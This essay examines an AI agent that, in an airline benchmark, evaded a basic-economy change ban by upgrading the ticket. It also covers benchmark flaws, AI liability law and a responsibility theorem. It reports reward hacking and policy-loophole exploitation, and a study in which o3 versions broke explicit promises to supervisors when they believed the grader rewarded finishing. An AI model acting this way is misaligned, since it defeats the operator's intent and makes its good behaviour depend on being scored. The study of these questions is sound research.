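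In its written reasoning, the model first described the ban on changes as clear. It then considered the cabin rule and concluded that the customer could upgrade to economy and, with an economy ticket, move his flights by two days. It noted that this would cost more but called it "a legitimate path within the policy".

Cao (2026) points out in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that the words "without changing the flights" have two possible meanings. They may mean that a customer can change cabin only if the flights stay the same, or that a cabin change need not involve a flight change. The upgrade satisfies even the stricter reading, because it leaves the flights unchanged. The policy leaves open whether a ticket sold as basic economy still counts as basic economy after an upgrade. It describes basic economy as "completely distinct" from economy, which slightly favours the model's reading.

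### A service or a way round the rule

Anthropic called the route "insightful (and legitimate)" in its announcement, but called the result "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" in the system card, a longer technical report on the model.

The argument for the model is that the airline sells upgrades and lets economy passengers change flights. A human agent who told a customer about both would be doing her job, and refusing would hide an option he was entitled to buy. The argument against it is that a ban on changes achieves little if anyone can avoid it by upgrading first. An experienced employee might realise this and refuse, even if the wording allowed the change.

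The price helps decide between them. Suppose a customer paid $100 for basic economy, and economy on that flight now costs $160. On the flight he wants, basic economy costs $120 and economy costs $180.

| What the customer does | Total paid | Seat on the new flight |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the refusal and buys a second ticket | $220 | Basic economy |
| Upgrades, then changes flights | $180 | Economy |
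| Upgrades, changes flights, then downgrades | $120 | Basic economy |

In the second row, the customer has paid the full current price of a flexible ticket, and the airline can resell his old seat. In the third, changing an unchangeable ticket has cost him $20. The policy's wording also permits the downgrade, which Anthropic mentions as an optional last step, but a change that includes it is very hard to defend as a service the airline meant to offer.

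The airline's aim matters too, but the simulated policy doesn't include a reason for the ban. The travel site Live and Let's Fly describes basic economy as a decoy, a low headline price that leads customers to pay more for a standard ticket. If that is the purpose, a customer who upgrades has done what the airline wanted. If the airline wants some passengers to be unable to change their plans, perhaps to predict how full its flights will be, the upgrade defeats that purpose however much the customer pays.

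It also matters whether the agent disclosed the route. The policy requires an agent to list the details of each change and get the customer's explicit yes, which protects the customer. It protects the airline less, because the airline's records would show an ordinary upgrade followed by an ordinary flight change. The agent couldn't easily check with a manager either, because the policy allows a transfer to a human only when the agent cannot handle the request itself. If the agent noted the reason for the upgrade on the booking, the airline could at least count such cases.

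If the customer kept the upgrade and knew what he was paying for, the route looks more like good service than evasion. Anthropic also found that the model stopped using such routes when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent changes by any route. This suggests that the model was not overriding the airline's known wishes to help the customer. Stating the intent also means that nobody has to think of every route beforehand.

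### A test that marks the same route right and wrong

The route surprised whoever wrote the expected answer to this task, but someone who worked on the test must have known about it. Cao, who works for the travel technology company Amadeus, found another task in which the expected answer is to upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flights. In a third task, under the same policy, the expected answer is to refuse a customer who has a family emergency.

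The two answers might be consistent, because in the task that permits the route, the customer is willing to upgrade if the agent tells him he has a basic economy ticket, so the agent doesn't have to suggest it. The policy tells agents not to offer procedures that come from neither the customer nor their tools. But an agent that took this literally could hardly explain the airline's rules to anyone.

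Cao ran three models four times each on all 50 airline tasks and found seven tasks that depended on an ambiguous rule. The models succeeded in 37% of attempts at those seven and 51% of attempts at the rest. GPT-5 did best of the three on the unambiguous tasks, at 64.5%, but had the largest drop, to 32.1% on the ambiguous ones. In the task that permits the upgrade, each model made both changes in a single step instead of two in one of its attempts. All three of those attempts produced the expected booking but got no credit.

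Other audits have found similar trouble. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the test's first version. Anthropic corrected several problems in the newer version, including the loopholes, and the score of its Claude Opus 4.5 model rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70% to 77.4%. Anthropic had an interest in these corrections, but Cao's findings independently support the complaint about loopholes. Sierra, the company behind the test, released a revised version, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026 that includes several of Anthropic's fixes. According to Cao, the revision changed individual tasks but left the ambiguous policy unchanged, so the two tasks still have opposite answers.

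The same test includes tasks about a shop. The shop's rules also contain gaps, but Cao found no effect on scores there. The shop's software blocks further changes once an agent has modified an order. An airline that wanted to stop the upgrade route could likewise program its booking system to reject flight changes on any ticket first sold as basic economy.

### Good behaviour for the sake of the score

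Anthropic concedes that in other settings, cleverly getting around a restriction could count as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A related worry is that an agent may do what its designers want only because it expects the program that grades its work to reward it.

Results alone often can't show whether an agent is pursuing the score or the intended goal. Both kinds of agent do the same thing when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and the one pursuing the score looks better when the grader is wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the wrong expected answer for 20 of them. An agent that always does what the designers intended scores 980, while one that always does what the grader rewards scores 1,000, so training on those scores would favour the second.

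*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate the two motives. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

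| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader far more than the early one. The 9% figure illustrates the problem well, because that copy nearly always kept its promise, and anyone who saw only the result would have called it honest. It apparently kept its promise because it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents had taught it that OpenAI's leadership did not.

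The figures are good evidence that more training of this kind can make a model depend more on its estimate of what the grader will reward. They are a poor guide to how often finished products behave this way, because the models tested were unreleased versions without safety training and the size of the effect varied between tasks.

The motive behind the airline route is harder to identify. The failing mark is some evidence against score-seeking, because a score-seeking model that knew the expected answer would have refused. But such a model might have wrongly guessed that the grader would reward solving the customer's problem. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to empathy, noting that the model once wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a customer whose relative had died. That is weak evidence because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can act on beliefs about its grader without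 writing them down. Researchers could settle the question with Højmark and colleagues' method by teaching two copies of the model opposite beliefs about how graders mark customer service and comparing how often each uses the route.

The customer gets the same flight whatever the agent's motive, but the airline has more reason to care about that motive, because an agent that works for a score may behave quite differently when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

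### Who answers for the agent's act

If a real agent had made the change, the customer could probably have held the airline to it. The best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its bereavement policy did not allow refunds for travel that had already happened.

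The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the site, even though the answer linked to the correct policy. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

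The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns false information, not a transaction that an agent carried out. But a customer whose flight an agent had changed would be in a stronger position than Moffatt. He would have paid the airline's asking price for a confirmed booking, and each step would have followed the airline's written rules. The airline could hardly call that an obvious error. The programmer's knowledge, which mattered so much in Quoine, would help neither side much because nobody programmed the route.

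Later law takes a similar approach. Since January 2026, a California statute, Assembly Bill 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The supplier of a system may be liable as well as the business that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of a group. It has not yet held Workday liable as an agent.

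How responsibility is divided between the airline and the model's developer would depend largely on their contract and on what each knew. Before November 2025, an airline might fairly have claimed that nobody expected an agent to combine the two rules. Anthropic has since published the route, along with wording that prevents it, so an airline that leaves the gap open can no longer fairly claim that the result was unexpected.

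### A theorem about when nobody can answer

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and AI agents no satisfactory division of responsibility exists. They set four requirements:

- Only those who helped cause an outcome may bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which that person or agent could foresee the outcome.
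- At least one share must be more than trivial.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups in which at least one person and one AI agent influence each other in a feedback loop. It also assumes that the loop settles into a stable state and that each AI agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and what the agent does independently.

Each agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. One is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. The other measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The agent's autonomy is the product of the two, and Λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *k* members, their shares can total at most

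k × (1 − Λ)

The shares can total at most k(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/k. With three members, that threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.70, the shares can total at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, so a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to nobody.

Few systems in use are likely to meet these conditions. The lowest limit is 0.5, for a loop of two, such as an agent and a manager who reviews its work and adjusts its instructions. Since autonomy is a product of two numbers no greater than 1, the agent could pass that limit only if the manager would not approve more than half its actions. Approval is also defined broadly. For an agent with ten possible actions, it includes anything the manager would do more than 5% of the time. An airline would presumably switch off a customer service agent long before it became that independent.

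None of the paper's three worked examples exceeds the limit either. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents scores 0.621, both below the limit of 0.67, and a government office has no feedback loop. The trading group exceeds the limit only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its agents' autonomy. They also test the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which checks that the mathematics is consistent but provides no evidence about real organisations.

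The requirement about foresight is also hard to accept. If the driver with epilepsy had a 1% chance of a seizure on each trip, he could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for the cyclist's injuries, which seems far too little. The problem arises even without a machine, since if two careless people cause an accident that had a 1% chance of happening, their shares of the responsibility can total no more than 2%. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result for groups below the limit by assuming that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%, which is false for most unlikely accidents.

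Courts don't usually divide responsibility in this way. Moffatt, for example, recovered his money from Air Canada without anyone having to decide which employee should have foreseen the chatbot's answer. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.
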